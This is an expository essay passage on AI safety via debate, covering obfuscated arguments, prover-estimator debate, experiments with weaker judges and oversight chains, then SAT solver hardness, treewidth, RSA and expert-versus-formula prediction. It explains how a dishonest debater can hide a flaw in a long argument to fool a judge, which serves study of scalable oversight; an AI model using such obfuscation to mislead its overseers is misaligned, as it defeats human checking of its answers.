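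An obfuscated argument fails here because Alice has to write out every step. If one contains an error, Bob can find it by going through the steps, which takes about as much work as writing them. For an argument of T steps, each debater needs on the order of T × log T computation. The number of human judgments does not depend on T, because the debaters can predict what a person would say about each step and developers need real people only for the step in dispute.

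Human judgments vary, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and plans to combine all the studies without clear flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see a clear flaw.

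The theorems make three main assumptions:

- A complete argument exists that the debaters can write out, and a person could check every step of it given enough time.
- The debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.
- Small changes in those judgments don't change the conclusion much. If every judgment shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most Kε, where K is a fixed number.

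The last assumption excludes many arguments. If an argument has a million steps that must all be right, K is about a million, because the small chances of error at each step add up. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is a thousand for a million steps.

The formula in the 2023 paper also requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step for K = 1, so reading the whole argument would take less human effort unless it had more steps than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a version with different constants using a proof-checking program. Practical training would presumably use far fewer raters and lose the guarantee.

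The first assumption limits the method most for learned judgments. A network can rate a chess position in one pass, while a written argument that every attack fails may be far too long to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the general point that a computation may be infeasibly long in a form people can judge, even when it is short in a form an AI can judge. Debaters then have to break the question down step by step without writing everything out, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

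*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater and studies protocols in which a single system proves its answer to the judge, again for computations that call on outside judgments.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, Bob says how likely each part of an argument is to be true, so he no longer has to point to the mistake (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2026).

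1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the answer.
2. Alice splits the question into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits it further.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim.

Alice scores when Bob's numbers in one round contradict his numbers from the round before, or when the person's final verdict contradicts them. If she didn't predict the direction of the error, the score counts against her.

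Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a large number into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob doesn't know where the factor is, so he gives each range a 10% probability of containing it. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't reliably say which of his probabilities is too high or too low. If she splits one range into ten again, Bob's probability for each part falls to 1%. She gains almost nothing from the obfuscation because she would have to find the factor to score.

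The main theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her reward low if her answers are often wrong. He needs more computation than she does, by a factor that includes q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per split. This term is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so each claim must be split into only a few subclaims. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly comparing it with the true answers, which nobody could compute for a hard problem. It shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

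For honest arguments to win, Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4.

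A proof that needs both of its halves has ρ = 2. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. Repeatedly halving a million steps takes twenty levels, and 2²⁰ is about a million, so checking every step would take about as much work. The method saves work only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject unstable arguments even when they are true, because the judge cannot distinguish them from false ones. Many of the honest physics arguments would probably be unstable, since an error in any one of their many steps could ruin them. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

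The guarantee also holds only on average. A debater trained this way should answer most questions correctly, but the judge may be wrong about an individual debate. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it by redefining stability.

### Where the argument runs out of reasons

A game of Go ends with a count, and a debate about primes ends with a test of one number. The digit game still ended with a learned evaluation, a trained network's guess from six pixels, although debate had replaced a judgment the network often got wrong with one it usually got right.

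Most debates about people, texts or policies would end in the same way. Whether a caffeine study has a clear flaw is a matter of opinion, and under the 2023 protocol raters settle it. If most raters share a misconception, the wrong answer wins no matter how honest the debaters are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers judgments that vary at random, and they leave open whether it can be extended to judges who are wrong about some questions.

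A judge does not need to understand everything in the last step. Irving and colleagues describe a dispute over a proof in an unfamiliar area of mathematics. If both sides agree that A is the left adjoint of B, that B is unique, and that left adjoints are unique, a person who has never heard of an adjoint can see that A must be unique too. This works for formal rules, but Irving and colleagues are less sure about concepts that people use skilfully and cannot define.

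Barnes and Christiano think expert knowledge is often of that kind. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in many conclusions that a layperson couldn't check by following any argument of reasonable length. The expert reasons with concepts that took years to learn and trusts them because they have worked before. A chess master who calls an attack dangerous can support the claim by playing the game to its end, but a critic who finds a review favourable in tone has no comparable final result to point to.

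Evidence can also be spread too widely for a single line of argument to cover, as it was in some of Ought's film reviews. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

Where knowledge is hard to support with such arguments, Barnes and Christiano considered trusting what the model has learned from data. They pointed to learning the prior as one way to justify that trust.

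### Experiments with judges who know less

Most experiments create a gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design in which two debaters have read a story that the judge has not, and can show the judge verified quotations from it. For comparison, the judge also hears from a single consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both cases.

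In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues studied debates between humans, many from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a consultant. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help from debaters.

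In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues modelled chains of oversight, in which each AI system supervises a slightly stronger one, for four games, including debate. When the strongest system was 400 Elo points above the first overseer, they estimated that the chance of successful oversight was below 52% in all four.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people as judges and more than 40 with language models as judges. The debates were about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge, and some versions combined the verdicts of several judges. People corrected their judgments through debate. Weaker language models did not benefit comparably in most settings, and the effects ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges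 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about weak judges.

This difference between people and models matters because Irving and colleagues expected that having people judge every debate would be too expensive, and planned to have trained models imitate human judges in most of them. If weaker models gain little from hearing a debate, developers will need either more human judges or models that imitate human judges much better.

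Story questions also leave little room for obfuscation, because a few quotations can settle many of them. The physics arguments that defeated Barnes and Christiano's debaters, by contrast, ran to dozens of steps.

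## Do the exponential costs arise in typical cases or only in the worst ones?

Most hardness theorems cover only the hardest input of each size, so they leave open how often such inputs arise in practice. This varies greatly by problem. Programs routinely solve enormous cases of some NP-complete problems, while encryption relies on problems that seem hard in almost every case.

### Satisfiability in practice

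The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some setting of the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Li, Poupart and van Beek (2014), in *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference*, give an example with six variables and five conditions, called clauses, which must all hold:

- x or not y
- x or y or z
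- y or not z or w
- not w or not z or v
- not v or u

The six variables have 64 possible settings, but a program that guesses x is false solves the formula without guessing again. The first clause then forces y to be false, the second forces z to be true, and the other three force w, v and u to be true.

If a guess leads to a contradiction, a modern SAT solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids the combination, a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh write in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) that such solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware and software checking. *SAT Solvers* (2009) recounts that at a 2009 workshop, Ed Clarke, who won the Turing Award for work on verification, and others claimed that solvers easily handle every SAT problem that arises naturally.

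Much smaller formulas can be too hard for the same programs. In random 3-SAT, each clause contains three variables picked at random and rules out one eighth of all settings. With r clauses per variable and n variables, the average number of solutions is (2 × (7/8)ʳ)ⁿ, which falls below one when r exceeds 5.19. In experiments, formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at a lower ratio, a little over four clauses per variable, and solving times peak near that point.

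Another hard family of formulas encodes the problem of fitting pigeons into too few holes, with at most one pigeon per hole. For 20 pigeons and 19 holes, the formula has 380 variables, and counting shows that no solution exists. A CDCL solver reasons only by combining pairs of clauses, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any such proof must grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. A short explicit proof exists, but it uses a kind of step that the solver can't take.

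Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the claim about natural problems on 766 hardware designs. For each design, they generated formulas to check whether the circuit could reach a forbidden state in exactly K steps, for K up to 100, and measured how solving time grew with formula size. They also tried an older type of solver that backtracks from contradictions without learning clauses.

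| Growth of solving time | With clause learning | Without clause learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

About a fifth of the designs showed exponential growth even with a modern solver, although the formulas came from the same benchmark and generating program. These growth classifications come from fitting curves to measured times, so they are not proofs. In one design, the time grew exponentially for odd K and linearly for even K.

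### Why are many industrial formulas easy?

One proposed explanation is the backdoor, a set of variables that leave the rest of the formula easy to solve once their values are fixed. If a formula with a million variables had a backdoor of 20, a solver could try all 1,048,576 settings of those 20 and finish each one quickly. But Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with solving time.

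Another explanation is community structure. The variables of an industrial formula tend to form clusters, with many clauses inside each cluster and few between them. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) cites a moderate correlation between clustering and solving time. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proves that SAT stays NP-hard for well-clustered formulas. Zhang and colleagues found strong clustering in both the linear and the exponential designs, so clustering cannot explain the difference between them.

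Singh and colleagues propose the proofdoor, which works much like Bellman's dynamic programming. For example, a formula describing 100 steps of a circuit splits into 100 chunks. After analysing the first 30, a solver needs to store only what they imply about the variables they share with the rest. If these summaries stay small and each chunk is simple, the formula has a short proof that no solution exists, and an idealised solver can find that proof in polynomial time.

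Zhang and colleagues checked whether real solvers build up such summaries in order. The check finished for 133 of 242 linear designs and 18 of 71 exponential ones. Among these, the solver had built the summaries in order in 102 linear designs (77%) and 7 exponential ones (39%). On most exponential designs, the summaries they could compute also grew exponentially, though other summaries might have stayed small. Because of this, and because the check timed out on most exponential designs, the evidence is better for the easy cases than for the hard ones.

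Shuffling the order of the clauses in the linear formulas and occasionally reversing a variable's sign made solving take more than eight times as long on average, even though neither change affects whether a solution exists. The time therefore depends on the order in which the solver works as well as on the problem.

### Treewidth

Treewidth describes more precisely when a problem is easy. Take four yes-or-no facts A, B, C and D in a ring, where each fact influences its two neighbours. A program that adds up the probabilities directly goes through 16 combinations. It can instead fix A and C, after which B and D no longer affect each other. For each setting of A and C, the program sums over B, sums over D, and multiplies the two sums, then it adds up the products. This way, it never handles more than three facts at once.

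Treewidth is one less than the number of facts a program must handle at once when it works in the best order, so the ring has treewidth 2. With n yes-or-no facts and treewidth k, the method goes through at most (n − k) × 2ᵏ⁺¹ combinations. For a ring of four facts this saves nothing, but for a ring of 100 it reduces the number of combinations from 2¹⁰⁰ to at most 784.

| How 100 facts are linked | Treewidth | Combinations |
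|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 396 |
| Ring | 2 | 784 |
| 10 by 10 grid | 10 | 184,320 |
| Every fact linked to every other | 99 | about 10³⁰ |

A network can have few links and still have a large treewidth. Chuzhoy notes in *Improved Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (2016) that treewidth grows in proportion to the number of points in an expander, a sparse but well-connected network.

Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that is a polynomial in the input size n multiplied by some function of a parameter k. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. The first method's running time still grows exponentially, but only in k, which may stay small.

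Treewidth explains less about SAT solvers than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues describe the treewidth of their hardware formulas as small, while Singh and colleagues describe the widths of such formulas as large. Both can be right if treewidth does not grow with the number of steps, K, but is already large for a big circuit. The running time of a program based on treewidth would then grow linearly with K on every design, but the constant factor could be far too large for practical use.

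Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, asked whether some other property of a network could make inference easy when treewidth is large. They considered the easiest network of each treewidth, with the hardest possible probabilities assigned to it, and proved under two assumptions that exact inference still takes more than polynomial time in the treewidth.

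Their proof uses the fact that any network with a large enough treewidth can be reduced to a large grid by deleting some points and links and merging some neighbours. Inference can reproduce these operations. To delete a link, a programmer gives it no influence, and to merge two neighbours, the programmer forces them to be equal. Any network that can be drawn without crossing lines can be obtained from a large enough grid in the same way, and inference on those networks is NP-hard. A fast inference method for any family of high-treewidth networks would therefore solve these NP-hard cases too.

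One assumption is that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits, which most theorists believe. The other was that the treewidth needed to guarantee a g by g grid minor grows only polynomially with g. Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved this in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (2013), and Chuzhoy and Tan lowered the bound to roughly g⁹ in *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (2019).

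The theorem still gives little idea of running times in practice. If SAT takes exponential time, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' formula combined with the g⁹ bound gives a minimum running time of about 2^(c × k^(1/18)), where k is the treewidth and c is a constant. Doubling the exponent takes a treewidth 262,144 times larger. For networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, the exponent grows much faster, with the square root of k.

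The theorem also assumes the worst-case probabilities for each network. Particular probabilities can make inference easier, as the noisy-OR rule does for negative findings in QMR-DT. Li and colleagues translated networks with noisy-OR rules into logical formulas designed to have low treewidth. Their program solved many networks that earlier exact methods could not.

### Can a theory of the mind require intractable computation?

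Many cognitive scientists model perception and language as Bayesian inference, in which the mind finds the most probable explanation of what it observes. Finding that explanation is NP-hard in general, yet people recognise objects and understand sentences in well under a second.

*The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) discusses the idea that human abilities must be tractable to compute because brains have limited resources. Van Rooij considers it too restrictive to require a polynomial-time method for every input, and proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead. This allows a theory's computation time to grow exponentially, but only with a parameter that stays small in the situations people face.

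Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard, just like finding the most probable one. Finding one with a probability of at least q is also NP-hard, for any fixed q between 0 and 1. They are responding to supporters of Bayesian models, who often say that the mind only approximates the computation.

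They accept that approximation programs often run fast and perform well, but they think this happens because researchers run them on inputs for which the problem is tractable. They therefore want modellers to state which inputs those are. For example, a model restricted to networks of small treewidth can find the most probable explanation exactly.

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that, unless P equals NP, any fast shortcut for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers for those inputs in a table and have a fast exact method. This is their reply to the common defence of approximation that a shortcut may fail on only a few inputs.

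This reply is weaker than it looks, because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A shortcut might fail on 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs of length 100, or about one in 10¹⁵. Nobody would notice these errors in an experiment, and people might make the same mistakes.

Another defence is that the shortcut gives the right answer on all the inputs that matter to people. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the theory then describes a different, restricted problem, which its proponents should specify. Both sides accept that people deal with special inputs, but they disagree about whether a theory is complete without describing them.

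The evidence on people is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases in which the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails but the fixed-parameter version works. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks people found harder were not the ones that are harder in theory.

Evolution or learning could have given people shortcuts suited to their surroundings, but finding good shortcuts is a computational problem too. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue that three popular theories explaining shortcuts this way only move the intractability from the individual to the evolutionary process.

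### What does a successful network prove?

If a trained network judges new cases well, that is strong evidence that those cases have structure. A yes-or-no judgment that followed no pattern would need a table of about 10²³⁶ entries to cover every black-and-white picture of 784 pixels. A network with 270 million 32-bit parameters holds 8.6 billion bits, enough for only a tiny fraction of that table, so if it does much better than guessing on new pictures, it must be using some regularity.

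The regularity a network learns may not be the one people care about. For example, it can classify a photograph of an animal by the background instead of the animal. High average accuracy can also hide failures on hard cases. If 95% of cases have an obvious answer, a network that is right 95% of the time may have learned nothing about the other 5%.

The structure need not have a description short enough for a person to check. Written out as text, 8.6 billion bits would fill roughly 360,000 pages, which is extremely short compared with the full table but far too long to read.

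A trained network sometimes has a shorter description than its weights, but as with perfect play in Go, the short description takes too long to use. AlphaGo Zero's training program would fit in a small file, but getting a judgment from it would require repeating millions of games of self-play. For a network trained on photographs, even the training program isn't a short description, because it would have to include the photographs.

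A short, readable argument may exist but be infeasible to find. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that finding a short refutation of a formula is NP-hard even when one exists. So if a long search for explicit rules fails, that is weak evidence that no such rules exist.

### Problems that are hard on average

Cryptography needs problems that are hard for nearly every input, because a code that can be easily broken for half of all messages is useless. In RSA encryption, everyone knows a large number N and an exponent e. To encrypt a message, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after division by N. Only someone who knows the two prime factors of N can easily recover the message.

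Suppose a program could decrypt just 1% of messages for some N. Anyone could then use it to decrypt every message:

1. Pick a random number r and multiply y by rᵉ. The result is the encryption of x × r, which is effectively a random message.
2. Run the program on it, and check the answer by encrypting it again.
3. If the answer is right, divide by r to recover x. If not, pick another r.

This takes about 100 attempts on average. For a given N, RSA therefore cannot be easy to break on a noticeable share of messages and hard on the rest.

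The same holds for a simple yes-or-no judgment. In 1988, Werner Alexi, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Claus Schnorr proved that anyone who could guess from y whether x is odd, noticeably better than chance, could decrypt the whole message. The owner of the key can answer at once, but as far as anyone knows, everyone else needs more than polynomial time on typical inputs. Nobody has proved this, and it is not known to follow even if P differs from NP.

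With RSA, the key's owner can quickly make a judgment that would take others an enormous amount of computation to reproduce, even on ordinary inputs. Once the owner reveals the factors, which take up less than a page, others can make it quickly too. A chess master has no comparably short piece of information that would let others quickly reproduce their judgment.

RSA is also an unusual case because people chose it for its difficulty. Judgments that networks learn from examples are instead selected for being learnable, since training would have failed if the examples had looked random. They are therefore unlikely to resemble RSA, but they may still lack short justifications, because a judgment can be easy to learn and still take a very long argument to defend.

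### What would have to be measured?

To show that making a real judgment explicitly takes exponential computation, researchers would need a study like Zhang and colleagues' on cases of increasing size. In diagnosis, for example, they could give a trained network and an explicit procedure the same cases, from patients with 10, 20 and 40 findings. The explicit procedure should only have to match the network's accuracy, because requiring perfect answers from it alone would inflate the computation it needs. It should also be allowed to store and reuse intermediate results, because otherwise part of the measured growth would come from repeated work, as it does when Fibonacci numbers are computed by plain recursion.

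Polynomial and exponential growth can be hard to tell apart over a small range of sizes. From size 10 to size 20, n⁵ and 2^(n/2) both grow by a factor of 32. From 20 to 40, n⁵ grows by a factor of 32 again, while 2^(n/2) grows by a factor of 1,024.

Researchers would also have to sample cases that people meet in practice and report typical and extreme search times separately. If the search for one patient in a hundred takes a million times longer than for the others, the average time is about 10,000 times the typical time. Cases that exceed the time limit also need separate treatment, because leaving them out would make search time appear to grow more slowly.

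Even a clear exponential curve would apply only to the procedures the researchers tried. Exact diagnosis, for instance, seemed exponential in the number of diseases until Heckerman found Quickscore. To rule out a better procedure, someone would have to prove that typical cases contain a problem already believed to be hard on average, such as factoring large numbers. No such proof is known for judging chess positions, diagnosing patients or interpreting film reviews.

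## Which expert judgments have been replaced by short explicit rules?

Many expert judgments take very little computation to replace. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a parolee will stay out of jail. An expert can read the file and form an impression, or a clerk can put the same facts into a formula. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found none in which the experts were better.

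Most of the formulas are weighted sums that a person could compute by hand. They do well where nobody can predict the outcome accurately and where experts have already reduced each case to a few meaningful numbers. Neither condition holds for chess positions or photographs.

### Experts against formulas

Psychologists call expert judgment clinical prediction and the use of explicit rules statistical prediction. In an example from Aegisdottir (2006), a psychologist's impression that a client may be suicidal is a clinical prediction. To make a statistical one, the psychologist would enter facts about the client into a formula, table or chart, which always gives the same answer for the same facts.

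*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier count by Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, formulas did better than experts in 64 studies, roughly tied with them in 64 and did worse in 8.

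*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that this result follows largely from the terms of the comparison. Meehl's problems have few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and researchers score the predictions only on average. Suppose that 70 out of every 100 parolees with a certain record stay out of jail. Someone who knows only that record does best by predicting success for all of them, and is right 70% of the time. An expert who picks out 20 of the 100 as likely failures on a hunch will be right only 62% of the time on average. To do better than the formula, the expert needs information that is not in the record.

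*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that the studies compare predictions of whether a patient is ill, which reveals little about how well doctors estimate the probability of illness. It concludes that this research is not enough to show that doctors should have to follow guidelines.

### Crude weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the weights in a linear formula hardly need to be right. In one example, Dawes predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students, using each student's entrance test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college. He put the three numbers on a common scale and added them with equal weights.

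The equal-weight sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the professors' later ratings. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes had that comparison for only 23 of the 111 students.

The table shows correlations with the true outcome in five studies. For the random weights, the researchers chose only the direction of each variable, for example that higher grades should count in a student's favour.

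| Prediction | Judges | Formula imitating a judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
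| Value assigned to an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Regression calculates the weights that best fit past cases, but when there are few cases, it also fits chance patterns in them. Dawes says regression may need 15 or 20 cases per variable to predict new cases better than equal weights do. In the study of psychiatric patients, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, regression clearly predicted better. Equal weights did better in the study of grades, which had only nine students per variable.

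Equal weights do well because moderate changes in the weights barely change the result. If X and Y are unrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80, and it is higher if X and Y tend to rise together.

Formulas that imitate a judge come closest to reconstructing expert judgment explicitly. Researchers collect a judge's predictions, find the weights that best reproduce them, and use the resulting formula in place of the judge. These formulas were more accurate than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists and all 80 Illinois judges. One explanation is that a judge follows a sensible policy inconsistently, while the formula applies it the same way every time. However, random weights did about as well, so the judges' own weights apparently contained little special insight.

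Dawes knew of only one published study in which formulas that imitated experts did not outperform them. Loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas that imitated them classified 72% correctly. After another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

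These formulas still need experts to supply their inputs. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a set of features for each, and rated the overall severity. They had no written rules for recognizing the features. Their severity ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the recorded features predicted survival. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and recording the relevant facts and bad at combining them, and Kuncel (2013) draws the same conclusion from later reviews.

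### Predicting reoffending

American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It takes in 137 facts about each person. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with 400 people recruited online, who each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted which of them would reoffend within two years. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, the recruits' median accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants.

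Dressel and Farid also fitted simple formulas. One that used the seven facts available to the participants was right 66.6% of the time. Another that used only age and the number of previous convictions did almost exactly as well as COMPAS, so COMPAS's other 135 facts apparently added almost nothing. However, 48% of these defendants were arrested again, so predicting that none would be was right 52% of the time. All the methods improved on that by less than 15 percentage points.

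Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result on the same data. On three other datasets, people did worse than the formulas. In one of these, which recorded arrests for violent crime, only 11% of defendants were arrested. COMPAS and a simple regression were both right 89% of the time. Participants who were told after each prediction whether it was correct were right 83% of the time. Those who got no feedback were right 60% of the time, because they expected far too many arrests.

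Accuracy is a poor measure here, since predicting no arrests also gives 89%. Lin and colleagues therefore compared how well each method ranked people by risk. In one test with 15 facts per person, the half of defendants that participants ranked riskiest included 58% of those who went back to prison, little better than a random half. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by a standard checklist and 80% when ranked by a regression. The regression improved with the extra facts, but the participants made little use of them. According to Scientific American, researchers who worked on the earlier study contested the new results.

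### Interpretable models and opaque ones

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers often don't need a complicated model, because short lists of rules and weighted sums usually do about as well as neural networks when the data are a table of meaningful variables. Her main example is a list of three rules based on age and past crimes that predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. One of the rules predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences.

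She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the model helped more than changing the algorithm, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data. Long lists of inputs also create errors. If a COMPAS form has 130 answers and staff mistype 1% of all answers, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

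Matching COMPAS is an easy test, since untrained people nearly matched it. *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Crim. Recid. Prediction* (2020) made a more demanding comparison, training interpretable and opaque models on records from Florida and Kentucky for six types of crime over two time spans. Several interpretable models predicted as well as the opaque ones.

Rudin would rather build a readable model from the start than translate an opaque one into rules afterwards. A set of rules that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong about it the other 10%. The rules can also match the model's verdicts while relying on factors the model doesn't use. Many models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, the rule "this person is black" could predict such a model's verdicts fairly well.

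In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models, arguing that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands and that evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. This is a good reason to use an opaque model if it is more accurate, but it doesn't show that opaque models are more accurate on tables of data. Rudin accepts that deep networks perform much better in computer vision, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. The concept bottleneck models for birds are one attempt at this.

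### The Fragile Families Challenge

Simple formulas may look good only because nobody has tried hard enough to beat them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables for each family, collected between a child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, the teams could also see six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

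Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 0 when predictions are no better than guessing the average for every family and 1 when they are perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is about 2.5% smaller.

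For comparison, Salganik and colleagues built a formula from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, although the teams used many different techniques.

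This is strong evidence that complicated models gained little from these data, but weaker evidence that the outcomes are unpredictable. The teams had about six times as many variables as families whose outcomes they could see. By Dawes's figure of 20 cases per weight, those 2,121 families are enough to set only about 106 weights, and a model would have needed far more families to learn how thousands of variables interact. The R² values are also hard to compare across outcomes, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, because some outcomes are much rarer than others. Only 6% of the training families, for example, had been evicted.

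Other kinds of input may be more informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used language models to predict cognitive ability and education from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The models did about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. A person or a network has to read an essay before it can go into a weighted sum, because an essay is not a short list of variables.

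### What makes a judgment easy to write out?

A formula can match an expert's accuracy without making the same judgments. An expert and a formula that are each right in about 65% of cases could disagree in up to 70% of them. This hardly matters in parole or admissions, where people want accurate predictions and don't mind whether they match the expert's. When only accuracy matters, low predictability makes replacement easier, because the formula only has to match the expert's modest accuracy.

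In chess, the rules determine the result of every position with perfect play, so better judgment keeps improving results. Small errors accumulate because each game takes many moves and the opponent exploits mistakes. A player who finds a good enough move 90% of the time gets through forty moves without a mistake in about 1.5% of games.

The number of cues matters less than how they combine. A formula needs one weight per cue if the cues add up, but many more if the effect of one cue depends on the others.

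| Yes-or-no cues | Weights if the cues add up | With a weight for every pair as well | One number for every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,576 |

At 20 cases per weight, twenty cues that add up require 400 past cases. A number for every combination would require about 21 million.

Some interactions barely reduce the accuracy of a simple sum. The ellipses in Dawes's table varied in size, elongation and shade of grey, and the experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying these in pairs and adding the three products. An equally weighted sum of the three still had a correlation of 0.97 with that value, because increasing any of them always increases the value. By contrast, no weighted sum of 20 bits has any correlation with their parity, because changing one bit always reverses the parity, in a direction that depends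 on all the other bits.

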